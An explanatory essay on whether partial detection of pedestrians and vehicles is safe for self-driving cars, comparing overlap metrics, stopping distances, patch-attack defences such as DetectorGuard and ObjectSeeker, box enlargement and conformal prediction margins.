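# Is detecting part of a pedestrian or vehicle enough for a self-driving car to act safely?

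## From a detected box to a braking decision

An object detector is the software in a self-driving car that finds pedestrians, vehicles and other obstacles in camera images. For each object, it outputs a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Some detectors output a cuboid instead of a rectangle, often with the help of lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. No detector places every box correctly. One kind of error is partial detection, where the box covers only part of the object. Researchers disagree about whether a car can act safely on such a box.

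Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 30 m ahead. The detector draws a box around him only from head to waist. Whether the car stops depends on how the rest of the software uses that box, because the detector doesn't control the brakes.

### The chain from camera to brakes

In a modular design, separate programs run one after another. The detector processes one camera frame at a time. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames and estimates its position and velocity. Many trackers report a new object only after it has appeared in several frames. Other software predicts how the object will move. The planner then uses the resulting list of objects to choose the car's path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

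Autoware, an open-source driving system that runs on ROS (the Robot Operating System), has this structure. *autoware_perception_msgs*, the ROS documentation for its data formats, lists separate formats for detected, tracked and predicted objects. For each recognised object, Autoware reports an identifier, the probability that the object exists, a class with a confidence level, its motion and its shape. So the information that later stages receive about an object's existence, class, position and size came originally from the detected box.

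The "where" needs some work, because a rectangle in an image carries no distance. With a single camera, software can infer one from the size of the box. In the pinhole model, which treats the lens as a single point, an object's height in the image is

h = f × H / d

where h is the height in pixels, H the object's true height, d its distance and f the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, use this relation to work out how large pedestrians appear to a car's camera. Turned round, it gives d = f × H / h. An error in the height of the box then becomes an error in distance, and software that relied on height alone would put a pedestrian with a half-height box twice as far away as he is. Lidar measures the distance directly and avoids that particular error.

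ROS's page on the *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module* package describes the rules Autoware's planner uses for an ordinary stop, as of the September 2026 version. The module ignores objects whose type is not on a list of types to stop for. It also ignores objects too far to the side of the car's path, with a separate margin for objects of unknown type. For an obstacle that remains, it inserts a stop point into the planned path, a set distance short of the obstacle, and then calculates how hard the car would have to brake to stop there. If the braking would be too hard, the module cancels the stop, because it does not handle emergency braking. If detection briefly loses the closest obstacle, the module retains that obstacle for a short, adjustable time.

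Two of these rules matter when a box is wrong. If the software places an obstacle too far away, it may set the stop point too late for ordinary braking. The class also matters, because a planner with a list of types will stop for a mislabelled pedestrian only if the wrong label is on the list too. *Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues, it seems rightly, that avoiding a collision does not in itself require the class, provided that the software knows the object exists and assumes the worst about how it may move.

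The car may have a further safeguard behind the planner. Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* describes a module that predicts the strip of road the car is about to cover, collects the obstacle points inside that strip and checks the closest one. The module can take these points from the point cloud, which is the set of surface points measured by a sensor such as lidar, or it can find where an object's box or outline, seen from above, cuts into the strip. A box that does not reach the strip yields no points, so the module does not brake for it.

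This test uses a view from above, so cutting off the pedestrian's box at the waist doesn't change the result, as long as the software has his position right. A box that misses part of an object's length or width is a more serious problem. If a van is backing out of a driveway and the detector boxes only its front half, which is still off the road, the box may not touch the strip even though the van does. If the module used the point cloud instead, it could brake for the van without any box.

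Later stages can do little to correct a detector's errors, according to Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*. A planner cannot reliably avoid obstacles that the detector has missed, misplaced or drawn too small, they write, unless it becomes so cautious that the driving suffers. The paper also describes end-to-end driving models, which use one jointly trained system to go from sensor data to a planned path. Recent models of this type often still compute detections and tracks along the way, so partial boxes can occur in them too, although it is harder to tell which properties of a box the rest of the model uses.

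### Two measures of overlap

To say how good a box is, researchers compare it with the ground-truth box, the one that human annotators drew around the object. The standard measure is Intersection over Union (IoU). Write P for the predicted box and G for the ground-truth box:

IoU = area(P ∩ G) / area(P ∪ G)

IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0, for boxes that do not overlap, to 1, for a perfect match. It falls when the predicted box leaves out part of the object or takes in too much background.

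Coverage asks only how much of the object's box lies inside the prediction:

Coverage = area(P ∩ G) / area(G)

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) call this coverage ratio Intersection over Area (IoA) in *ObjectSeeker*, Bansal and colleagues call it IoG, and Liao and colleagues call it IoGT. A ratio of 1 means the predicted box encloses the whole ground-truth box, which is called containment.

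The two measures can disagree badly. Let the pedestrian's ground-truth box have an area of 1, and consider two predictions:

- A box around his upper half has an area of 0.5, all of it shared. The two boxes together cover an area of 1, so IoU is 0.5. Coverage is also 0.5.
- A box of area 2 that contains him with room to spare shares an area of 1 with his box. Together they cover an area of 2, so IoU is again 0.5. Coverage is 1.

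These boxes have the same IoU, even though one leaves out the man's legs and the other covers his whole body. Bansal and colleagues give a related case, in which two road users stand close together and the detector draws one large box around both. The box's IoU with each of them is below 0.5, but it is good enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting them.

Coverage also has a weakness, because it doesn't penalise oversized boxes. A box around the entire image has a coverage of 1 for every object in it, and a car that braked for such boxes would never move.

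Neither IoU nor coverage takes into account where the car is, so both can miss which of two errors is more dangerous. Liao and colleagues show two predictions for a truck ahead of the car that have the same IoU, although one places the truck too near and the other too far away. The one that is too far away is more dangerous, because the car may plan to use road that the truck already occupies. Coverage measured from above would also be the same for both predictions if both boxes have the truck's true size and are off by the same distance, since each would overlap the truck by the same amount.

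### Missed detections, false detections and recall

Usually a detection counts as correct, a true positive, if it has the right class and its IoU with the ground-truth box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. A predicted box that fails this test is a false positive, or false detection. An object without any correct box is a false negative, or missed detection. Two ratios summarise the counts:

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

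Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its boxes that were correct. Neither measure identifies which objects the detector missed. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a street scene containing four vehicles. A detector that finds two of them has a recall of 0.5, whether the two it missed were both far away or included the car directly ahead.

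These counts treat partial detection oddly. The box around the pedestrian's upper half has an IoU of exactly 0.5, which does not exceed 0.5. So at that threshold the scoring records one false detection and one missed detection, for a box that sits squarely on a real person. A different criterion gives a different verdict on the same box:

| Criterion for a correct detection | Box around the upper half | Box of twice the area, containing him |
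|---|---|---|
| IoU above 0.5 | Fails | Fails |
| Coverage above 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Coverage of at least 0.8 | Fails | Passes |
| Containment | Fails | Passes |

Researchers use all of these coverage criteria. Bansal and colleagues set their threshold at 0.8. Xiang and colleagues leave theirs adjustable between 0 and 1, and say they aim for boxes that have the right class and cover at least part of each object. They work on defences against patch hiding attacks, in which someone places a printed pattern in the scene to make a detector miss an object. Their main result is a certified recall, the share of objects for which they can prove that the defence meets its criterion against every patch of a stated kind. This figure means little without the criterion, because a looser threshold lets more objects count.

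Missed detections are the more obvious danger, but false ones can also be unsafe if they make the car brake hard in traffic. Gong and Wang note in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* that false activations of emergency braking can cause unnecessary harsh braking in city buses. Bansal and colleagues are therefore too generous when they say that a detector that reports obstacles where none exist could make driving impossible but "is still safe". A designer cannot solve the problem simply by making every box very large.

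### Whether the car can stop in time

Whether an error in the box matters depends on how much distance the car has left to stop. In this example, a car drives at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) straight towards a pedestrian who is 1.75 m tall and standing still. Its camera is 1.4 m above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, about the same as the camera Dollár and colleagues used. The system takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². These values are illustrative and don't describe any particular vehicle.

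The stopping distance is the distance travelled during the reaction time plus the distance travelled while braking. For speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a:

Stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

The car covers 6.9 m before the brakes act and 13.8 m while braking, about 20.7 m in all. If the pedestrian is 30 m away, that leaves 9.3 m. At 13.9 m/s the car covers that distance in roughly 0.7 s, so the detector, tracker and planner can delay by no more than that before braking can no longer prevent a collision.

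Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, here 30 / 13.9, or about 2.2 s. The car needs longer than that to stop, 0.5 s plus 13.9 / 7, or about 2.5 s, yet it does not hit the pedestrian. Time to collision assumes a constant speed, whereas a braking car covers less ground with every second, so comparing the two times can be misleading.

In the camera image, the pedestrian is 1,000 × 1.75 / 30, or about 58 pixels tall. If the camera points level, objects at its height appear on the horizon line, so his feet are about 47 pixels below that line and the top of his head is about 12 pixels above it. Software can also use the camera's height to estimate distance from the point where an object meets the road, but for a pedestrian it must locate the feet.

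The stopping distance depends heavily on the assumed reaction time and deceleration. Latin NCAP's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (for Vulnerable Road Users)* gives a deceleration of up to 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², for emergency braking systems. With the same reaction time, that would shorten the distance to about 17 m. Bansal and colleagues assume 7.5 m/s² and a computing delay of 0.1 s, which gives about 14 m. The default settings of Autoware's emergency brake are much more cautious: a response time of 1 s, a deceleration of 3 m/s² and an extra margin of 2 m. With those settings, a car at 50 km/h needs 48 m, so the pedestrian at 30 m is already too close. (These settings determine when the module calls for a stop. The car may brake harder.) Whether a rough box leaves enough time to stop therefore depends on the speed, delay and braking force.

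### Three answers

Researchers have given three different answers to the question of what a box must get right.

- Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, hold that detecting part of a pedestrian or a car is already sufficient for an autonomous vehicle to make the correct decision.
- Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, propose to count a pedestrian detection as safe only if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one, since a planner may treat whatever lies outside the box as free road.
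- Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, judge a detection by how accurately it gives the distance from the car and its path to the nearest part of the object's boundary, because the car sets its speed and steering by those distances.

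## The view that detecting part of an object is enough

The claim that detecting part of an object is enough comes from computer security. Xiang and Mittal built DetectorGuard as a defence against patch hiding attacks. They count a defence as successful if the detector finds the object correctly in the normal image and, once an attacker has added a patch, the system either detects part of the object or raises an alert.

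An appendix to the paper gives two reasons for accepting a partial box. The first is that the attacker may put the patch anywhere, including on the object itself, so it may cover most of what a detector could recognise. The second is that detecting part of a pedestrian or car is enough for a self-driving car to make a correct decision. The first reason concerns what a detector can achieve, while the second is a claim about safety that could be true or false whatever the patch covers.

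Xiang and Mittal give the safety claim one sentence, but more can be said for it. Suppose the detector boxes the pedestrian 30 m ahead in the car's lane only from head to waist. The car has to stop short of him whether he is 1.75 m tall or half that, so leaving his legs out of the box doesn't affect the decision to brake. If lidar supplies the distance, it doesn't affect where the car stops either. With no box at all, the planner would treat the lane as empty. Yet at an IoU threshold of 0.5, both cases count as misses. As the car gets closer, the pedestrian will also appear larger in later frames, and the detector will have more chances to correct the box.

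Xiang and Mittal also argue that a self-driving car can still stop and avoid a collision if its detector mistakes a car for a pedestrian. This is one reason they concentrate on hiding attacks. A second classifier can re-examine the contents of a box and correct its label, but only if the detector has drawn a box. They make an exception for tasks in which the label matters a great deal, such as reading traffic signs.

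The example works because cars and pedestrians should both be on a planner's list of types to stop for. Other wrong labels may not be on that list. A wrong label can also make the software mispredict how an object will move, for instance if it labels a cyclist as a pedestrian and predicts walking pace.

### How a defence can force a larger box

Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard has a setting that increases the size of the box the attacker leaves, so the system does not have to accept a very small one. To understand this setting, one needs to know how the system detects an attack.

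DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second program that marks, on a coarse map of the image, where it finds signs of an object of any class. Each point on this map depends on a region of only 33 × 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only the points near it. On a 416 × 416 image, the map has 48 rows and 48 columns, and a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most 8 of each. DetectorGuard then erases the marks inside every box the ordinary detector reports. If the remaining marks form a large enough cluster, it raises an alert, because the detector seems to have missed an object.

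The program marks a place only if its score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is high and only the pedestrian's chest is marked, a small box on his chest clears all the marks and the attack goes unnoticed. A lower threshold may produce marks from his head to his shoes, so the same box leaves a cluster of marks. To avoid an alert, the attacker has to let the detector draw a box that clears most of them.

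A lower threshold also marks more of the background, which causes more false alerts. For PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Xiang and Mittal chose a setting that would keep false alerts below 1% of unattacked images if the ordinary detector were perfect. On KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car, the rate was between 1.4% and 1.7%, depending on the detector. At ten frames per second, a rate of 1.5% means a false alert about every seven seconds on average, though the alerts would probably come in bunches because successive frames look alike. In the use that Xiang and Mittal describe, an alert gives control back to the driver, and few drivers would tolerate that for long. Xiang and Mittal tested only single images, and suggest that running the defence on a subset of video frames could reduce false alerts.

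It is not clear how much the threshold helps in practice, because Xiang and Mittal measure its effect on false alerts and certified recall but not how large the forced boxes become. The matching rule also has a loophole, since it ignores a box's class and the object it belongs to. If the pedestrian is standing in front of a parked van, a box around the van clears his marks too. DetectorGuard then raises no alert, even though the van is the only object reported to the planner.

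### From an argument to a criterion

ObjectSeeker, a later defence by Xiang and colleagues, defines detecting "part" of an object as coverage above an adjustable threshold, T. A box with the wrong class has zero coverage by definition, so this criterion is stricter about labels than DetectorGuard's. The main results use T = 0, the most lenient setting for size, which accepts "even just a tiny part of the object".

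ObjectSeeker's method naturally produces partial boxes. It divides the image along 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, one at a time. For each line, it masks one side and then the other, which makes 120 masked images in total, and it runs an ordinary detector on each. Some masks remove the whole patch and leave only clean pixels, but a mask may also remove part of the pedestrian. The detector then draws a box around the part that is still visible.

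ObjectSeeker must also remove duplicates, and this weakens the guarantee further. It drops a box found on a masked image if a box from the unmasked image covers more than 60% of it. The attacker may control that other box, so the proof has to assume the worst about where it lies. If M is the box from the masked image and G the ground-truth box, the final output is certain to contain a box whose coverage is at least

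(0.6 × area(M) − area of M outside G) / area(G)

For a masked box that fits the pedestrian's upper half exactly, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so he counts as protected at T = 0 but not at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the size of M doesn't matter, so a box around one hand would be enough if the detector labels it "person" and more than 40% of the box's area lies inside his ground-truth box.

The criterion may guarantee even less than that, because coverage is measured against the annotators' rectangle, and a rectangle around a walking person has empty corners. A predicted box that overlaps only an empty corner has coverage above zero but contains none of the person.

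In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to measure attacks instead of defences. Researchers usually judge a patch by how far it lowers mean average precision (mAP), a score that averages a detector's precision over different levels of recall. Cao and colleagues argue that mAP can fall sharply while the detector still responds to every pedestrian. The patch may break one box into several fragments, or shrink it until its overlap with the true box (IoU) falls below 0.5. Both cases count as misses, but they argue that a car would still slow down or stop to avoid the "smaller" pedestrian.

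Their alternative, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), works in three steps:

1. A pedestrian counts as hidden if IoU(G, P) = 0 for every predicted box P, where G is the pedestrian's ground-truth box.
2. An image counts as successfully attacked if at least one pedestrian in it is hidden.
3. PASR = successfully attacked images / images tested.

For G, Cao and colleagues use the boxes that the detector drew before they added the patch, so a pedestrian it had already missed is not counted. Suppose an image shows four pedestrians. The attack fails if the detector draws a sliver of a box on each of them, but succeeds if it draws three perfect boxes and misses the fourth pedestrian. Cao and colleagues defend this image-level count by arguing that one undetected pedestrian is enough for a collision and by citing braking-test rules that allow no failures.

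Their complaint about mAP is well founded, because a patch can greatly lower a detector's mAP while hiding few additional people. On Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, mAP fell from 83% with a patch of random noise to 53% with a patch from an earlier attack called T-SEA, while PASR rose only from 23% to 26%.

PASR can understate danger because a box drawn for one person can count for another. If two people walk shoulder to shoulder and the patch hides one of them from the detector, the box around the other will probably touch the hidden person's ground-truth box, and the attack counts as a failure. PASR can also overstate danger, since a hidden pedestrian far away on the pavement counts as much as one in the car's lane.

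### The source cited for the driving claim

Cao and colleagues state that fragmented and undersized boxes do not prevent a car from stopping, and they cite *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, a 2024 conference paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues. That paper is about why a patch that fools a detector through one camera often fails through another.

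Wei and colleagues' experiments do not test the driving claim because they include no vehicle, planner or brakes. The researchers added patches digitally to 288 test images showing 855 people, and took 720 photographs of printed patches with two cameras and four phones. In both cases they measured the detector's average precision and the share of correct detections that the patch removed.

They found that these two measures can disagree. T-SEA looked strong by average precision but weaker by the share of detections removed, which they attributed to the detector drawing several boxes on one person. This supports what Cao and colleagues say about misleading scores, but it doesn't show how a car responds to such fragmented detections.

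Cao and colleagues don't supply that evidence either. For their physical test, they used a phone inside a car moving at about 7 km/h to film a standing pedestrian, then ran detectors on the video. In an appendix they write, more tentatively, that a box with a small overlap "may still offer weak cues", but in the same sentence they say that it will trigger cautious behaviour.

### What the safety claim assumes

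Written out in full, the argument that a partial box is enough needs six premises:

1. Stopping or slowing down is the right thing for the car to do.
2. The box lies on the object.
3. The distance that the software assigns to the object is about right.
4. The detection comes while the car still has room to stop.
5. The detection persists long enough for the tracker to report the object and for the planner to respond.
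6. The planner acts on the object by braking.

If all six premises hold, the car stops and the incomplete box does no harm. They may well all hold for a pedestrian standing in the lane in clear weather, in front of a car with lidar, which is why the view is attractive. But some overlap between the box and the object establishes at most one premise, that the box lies on the object, so the other five need separate evidence.

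The two defences and PASR directly test only the premise that the detection overlaps the object, and they test it in the weak form described above. The premise that stopping is right rests on the choice of examples, a pedestrian or a car that the self-driving car must not hit. A self-driving car about to pass a parked van has to detect where the van ends, and a box around part of the van may not show that.

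None of the experiments estimates distance. KITTI includes laser measurements, but Xiang and Mittal used only its camera images. Treating a partly detected pedestrian as a "smaller" one is therefore a problem, because software that infers distance from the height of a box will place a smaller pedestrian farther away.

There is a little evidence on timing. DetectorGuard took between 56 and 70 milliseconds to process a KITTI image when its two main programs ran in parallel, and a car at 50 km/h covers at most a metre in that time. This does not establish how far away the pedestrian is when a usable box first appears. Cao and colleagues filmed only the last 20 m of the approach because they considered successful attacks from farther away unlikely to be a serious danger. This is reasonable for their car, which at 7 km/h could stop in little more than a metre, given the reaction time and braking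 assumed in the 30 m example. Under the same assumptions, a car at 50 km/h needs 20.7 m to stop, so a box that first appeared anywhere in the filmed stretch would come too late.

The evidence for this view raises a problem about how long a detection must last. Both defences certify single images. Cao and colleagues used video, and reported that their patch kept the pedestrian undetected for a continuous 2.3 s, ending in the collision. But an approach of 20 m at 7 km/h takes about ten seconds, so the detector must have drawn a box on him at some point before that. If any box were enough to make a car stop, this car would have had ample room to stop, and the attack would have been harmless. Requiring the detection to last for several frames would avoid that conclusion, but PASR scores each image separately and has no such requirement.

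That the planner will brake is pure assumption, since none of these experiments includes a planner.

### What can be asked when a patch covers the object

The feasibility claim is better supported. In the DetectorGuard tests, the patch took up about 0.6% of the image, and nearly 45% of the objects in KITTI are smaller than that. A patch may hide such an object completely. Xiang and colleagues exclude these cases because not even a human could detect the object. When only a hand and a shoe remain visible, it would be unreasonable to fail a detector for an inexact box.

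Still, the claim does not justify everything the criterion allows. A patch on a pedestrian's chest leaves his head and feet visible, and a good detector could in principle work out the full box from those. The criterion also accepts a partial box when the patch is beside the object or far away and hides none of it. Occlusion cannot justify a partial box in those cases, and Xiang and colleagues' own results suggest that a stricter standard would lower certified recall only slightly there. As they raised T, certified recall fell sharply for patches on the object but stayed roughly level for patches elsewhere until T became large. They chose T = 0 for the main results to compare ObjectSeeker fairly with DetectorGuard.

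Even when no detector could find more than a sliver of an object, the car still has to respond to it. DetectorGuard's alert is a partial solution. In the example at 30 m, a driver who took over would have to be braking within about 1.2 s of the alert, and a car without a driver would need some other response, such as braking whenever an alert occurs. ObjectSeeker never raises an alert, so its planner would have only the sliver to base its response on.

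## The view that the box must cover the whole object

If a planner receives only a small part of a pedestrian, it may treat the space occupied by the rest of the body as free road. Cheng and colleagues base their definition of a safe detection on that danger. They consider the hazard of software failing to properly identify a pedestrian who is in plain view and within a certain distance of the car. Developers commonly define "properly" using a standard score such as IoU, but Cheng and colleagues object that the link between that score and a collision is unclear.

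To show this, they compare four predictions for a pedestrian, with a planner that keeps no extra distance from the boxes it receives:

- The box misses him altogether, so IoU is 0.
- The box covers much of him and leaves a part outside, with IoU above 0.5. This is unsafe.
- The box is far too big but contains him, with IoU below 0.5. A planner that never enters the box cannot hit him.
- The box matches his label exactly, so IoU is 1.

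IoU therefore gives an unsafe box a better score than a safe one, which is why Cheng and colleagues require containment instead. (Read literally, their demand that the box "strictly" contain the label would fail even the exact match. They keep the definition informal, and presumably mean that no part of the label may lie outside.)

Much of the disagreement arises because Xiang and Mittal think of a car that has to stop, whereas Cheng and colleagues' argument matters most for a car that drives past. If a pedestrian is standing at the edge of the lane and the box leaves out his nearer shoulder, a car that steers around the box with no clearance will hit the shoulder. Requiring the box to contain the whole pedestrian rules out that error, but it also rejects the head-to-waist box in the middle of the lane, where the missing legs may make no difference to the braking.

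### Enlarging every box

Cheng and colleagues don't try to train a better detector. They add a step after it that makes every box larger, and they set the amount as follows:

1. For each predicted box in the training images that fails to contain its label, measure how much wider and taller it would have to be to do so.
2. Take the largest width ratio and the largest height ratio.
3. While the car is driving, enlarge every predicted box by those two ratios.

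In one example, three boxes need width ratios of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 and height ratios of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. Applying the largest ratio in each dimension makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall, including the third, which needed no enlargement. A single bad box in the training data can therefore determine how much all the others are enlarged.

The ratio can get large quickly. If the centre of the box stays fixed, the box around the pedestrian's upper half must become three times as tall to reach his feet, and it then also extends half his height above his head. A box that is cut off on one side only, with an IoU of t, needs a ratio of 2/t − 1 in that direction, which is 3 for an IoU of 0.5 and 1.5 for 0.8.

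Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, treat the problem more generally. They assume that the detector's IoU with the true box always exceeds some threshold, and prove how much the detected box must then be enlarged to guarantee that it contains the true one. They also prove that less enlargement is enough if the planner keeps a fixed buffer. This brings the two views closer together. If a planner passes every pedestrian with half a metre to spare, it is still safe when the box leaves out 10 cm of a pedestrian's shoulder.

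### What the proof assumes

Cheng and colleagues wrote their safety argument in logical notation and checked it with PVS, a program for verifying proofs. They wanted to prove that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian in the car's operating conditions. Their first version assumed that the training data faithfully represent those conditions and that the enlarged boxes cover every label in the training data. The conclusion didn't follow from these two premises, so they had to add that each label surrounds its pedestrian, and that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. The four premises together prove the conclusion.

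The addition about labels is useful because annotators do sometimes cut off a foot or an elbow. Cheng and colleagues also use it to criticise methods that calculate confidence in a safety argument from confidence in its premises. With such methods, someone who was 100% sure of the first two premises might have calculated 100% confidence in a conclusion that those premises don't support.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about training data, however. Formally, the premise is that anything true of the detector's boxes on every training image is also true on every image the car will encounter. Cheng and colleagues call this condition extremely strong and adopt it to keep the example simple. No real detector satisfies it. For example, a pedestrian in an unusual pose may need a ratio of 2.0 when no training image required more than 1.9.

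The premise that enlarged boxes cover every label also fails if the detector missed anyone in the training data, because a missed person has no box to enlarge. Cheng and colleagues limit their remedy to pedestrians whom the detector has found but boxed imprecisely.

Even if all its premises hold, the proof shows only that the box covers the object, not that the car avoids a collision. A box in an image gives only a range of directions from the camera. A planner that avoided all those directions couldn't hit the pedestrian, but it would also have to treat all the road behind him as blocked. A planner that works on a map of the road also needs his distance. If the software places him 10 m too far away, the box can fully contain him in the image while the map shows free road where he is standing.

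### Coverage ranked by risk of collision

Containment requires the predicted box to cover the whole object, and it applies the same standard to every pedestrian within range. Risk Ranked Recall, the measure that Bansal and colleagues propose, relaxes both conditions. It counts an object as detected if the predicted boxes cover at least 80% of its ground-truth box, whatever the class label, and it calculates recall separately for three groups of objects.

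The groups depend on what could happen before the car can stop. For a speed v, a maximum deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a computing delay of 0.1 s, Bansal and colleagues calculate the time to stop as

(v + 7.5 × 0.1) / 7.5 + 0.1

At 50 km/h, this is about 2.05 s. An object poses an imminent risk if it would collide with the car within that time, assuming both keep their present speed and heading. It poses a potential risk if they could collide with some change of speed or direction. To test for potential risk, Bansal and colleagues draw a circle of radius ½ × 7.5 × t² around the place where each would be after t seconds, and check whether the circles could touch. All other objects form the third group.

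The pedestrian 30 m ahead in the lane is not quite an imminent risk, because the car would cover 28.5 m in 2.05 s, but he is clearly a potential risk. The circles are generous, since they allow for a pedestrian who is standing still to move almost 16 m in any direction in 2.05 s.

Even so, only 952 of the 27,973 labelled objects (3.4%) posed a potential risk in 24 driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. None posed an imminent risk, as one would expect in ordinary, competent driving. The most important group was therefore untested, and Bansal and colleagues call for simulated data that includes such objects.

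They ran three detectors on these images at three resolutions. Lowering the resolution reduced ordinary recall more than it reduced recall for the objects at potential risk. They take this as a reason to add a fast, low-resolution detector for collision avoidance, and note that one of the three, YOLOv3, takes 44% as long at its lowest resolution as at its highest. But the comparison is not quite fair, because ordinary recall required an IoU of at least 0.8, while recall for the objects at potential risk required a coverage of at least 0.8. The coverage threshold is easier to reach because IoU can never exceed coverage, so some of the difference may come from the looser criterion and not from the choice of objects.

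The 80% threshold is also a share of the object, so the length a box can miss grows with the object's size. A box can pass while leaving out the lowest 35 cm of a 1.75 m pedestrian, or the last 2.4 m of a 12 m bus seen from the side. A car could hit the part of the bus that the box leaves out.

### Margins with a stated probability

Cheng and colleagues' ratio comes with no estimate of how often it will fail. Conformal prediction supplies one. It is a statistical method that measures a trained model's errors on held-out data, called calibration data, and uses them to set a margin for new predictions. In its simplest form for boxes, it works like this:

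1. Run the detector on the calibration images and pair each true box with its prediction.
2. For each pair, find the smallest number of pixels that, added to every side of the predicted box, would make it contain the true one. This is the pair's score.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin for every new box.

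With 999 pairs and an error rate of 10%, the margin is the 900th smallest score. If the new object comes from the same kind of data, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the margin has at least a 90% chance of being large enough. This holds for any detector, but a poor one gets a larger margin.

*Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees* (de Grancey, Adam and colleagues, 2022), an early application of the method to boxes, used pedestrian detection as its example. The method can also set a separate margin for each side of the box. The allowed error rate must then be divided among the sides, and *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that giving each of the four coordinates a quarter of it is sufficient. For 90% containment, each side may fail 2.5% of the time.

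An ordinary detector of railway signals rarely met the containment standard in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023). Its original predictions entirely covered only 10.6% of the true boxes it had found. Adding a fixed margin in pixels to each predicted box raised the share to 92.1%, and adding a margin proportional to the box's size raised it to 89.4%. The target was 90%.

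A designer can also settle for a box that covers only part of the object. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) distinguishes between capturing the entire box with a chosen frequency and covering a chosen share of its pixels. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on everyday photographs, with an error rate of 5% for the position of the box. With the DETR detector, containing whole objects required boxes about 1.58 times as long on each side, or roughly two and a half times the area. Covering 95% of the objects' area on average required sides only 1.06 times as long.

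Andéol and colleagues consider the weaker guarantee sensible in general but accept that some critical applications need the box to cover the whole object. For a car, the average is a problem because it is still 95% when the boxes cover nineteen pedestrians completely and the twentieth not at all.

How much the boxes must stretch also depends on the detector. At an error rate of 10%, requiring boxes to contain the whole object stretched DETR's boxes by a factor of 1.3 and those of YOLOv8, another common detector, by 3.9.

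### What the probability leaves out

Most of these guarantees cover only objects that the detector has found, a limit that Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) state in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*. In their experiments, an object counts as found if the predicted box's IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. A box around only a pedestrian's head and shoulders would fall below that threshold and count as a miss, so it would affect neither the margin nor the reported success rate. The calculation therefore excludes the worst partial detections, which are the ones this dispute is about.

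Andéol and colleagues' method counts missed objects. It pairs every labelled object with the nearest predicted box, enlarges that box, and records an error if the box still doesn't contain the object. To reduce errors, it also lowers the confidence a detection needs, so that fewer objects go without a box. With DETR, this left an average of 19 to 26 boxes per image, depending on the setting. The method doesn't limit false detections, and some combinations of settings produced boxes as large as the whole image. A missed pedestrian can also count as covered because the box around someone beside him has grown to include him, which is good enough for a planner that avoids the entire box.

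The probability is an average over many objects and many possible sets of calibration data, so the chance of covering a particular pedestrian may be above or below 90%. Successive video frames look alike, so the box could fail to cover the same person throughout the car's approach. The calculation also assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, so a margin set on clear days carries no guarantee in snow.

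Timans and colleagues show that coverage can be uneven. They tested three kinds of margin on BDD100k, a large set of driving images, with a target coverage of 90%. The first was a fixed number of pixels for each side of the box and each object class. The second grew with the disagreement among five detectors, and the third used extra outputs trained to predict how far off each side might be.

| Margin | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
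|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 99.9% | 96.8% | 76.6% |
| Scaled by disagreement | 87.4% | 89.9% | 93.0% |
| Predicted for each box | 97.8% | 94.5% | 80.0% |

With the fixed margin, overall coverage was 91%, but the margin failed for almost a quarter of the large objects, those with boxes of more than 96 × 96 pixels. With the camera from the 30 m example, a pedestrian half a metre wide reaches that size only within about 10 m. These failures are less alarming than they would be farther away, because the same error in pixels is a smaller distance. Still, the 91% average is a poor guide to coverage of the objects the car is about to reach.

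### The price of larger boxes

A margin of a given number of pixels covers more width the farther away the object is. In the worked example, where the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a 6-pixel margin adds 0.18 m on each side of a pedestrian at 30 m and 0.48 m at 80 m. If the pedestrian is standing on the pavement 0.3 m from the lane, his enlarged box reaches 0.18 m into the lane at 80 m, and the planner may slow down for him. At 30 m, the box stops 0.12 m short of the lane.

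Six pixels is small compared with the fixed margins that Timans and colleagues needed on BDD100k, which averaged about 26 pixels on each side. With this camera, 26 pixels would be 0.8 m at 30 m and 2.1 m at 80 m. Their average includes buses and trucks, so the margin for pedestrians alone may be smaller. But a 26-pixel margin would extend the boxes of many people on an ordinary pavement into the car's path.

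The resulting braking can endanger whoever is behind. Suppose a car is following the self-driving car at 50 km/h, one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react. If the self-driving car brakes at 7 m/s² for a pedestrian who isn't in its lane, and the driver behind brakes equally hard, the following car still hits it at about 35 km/h.

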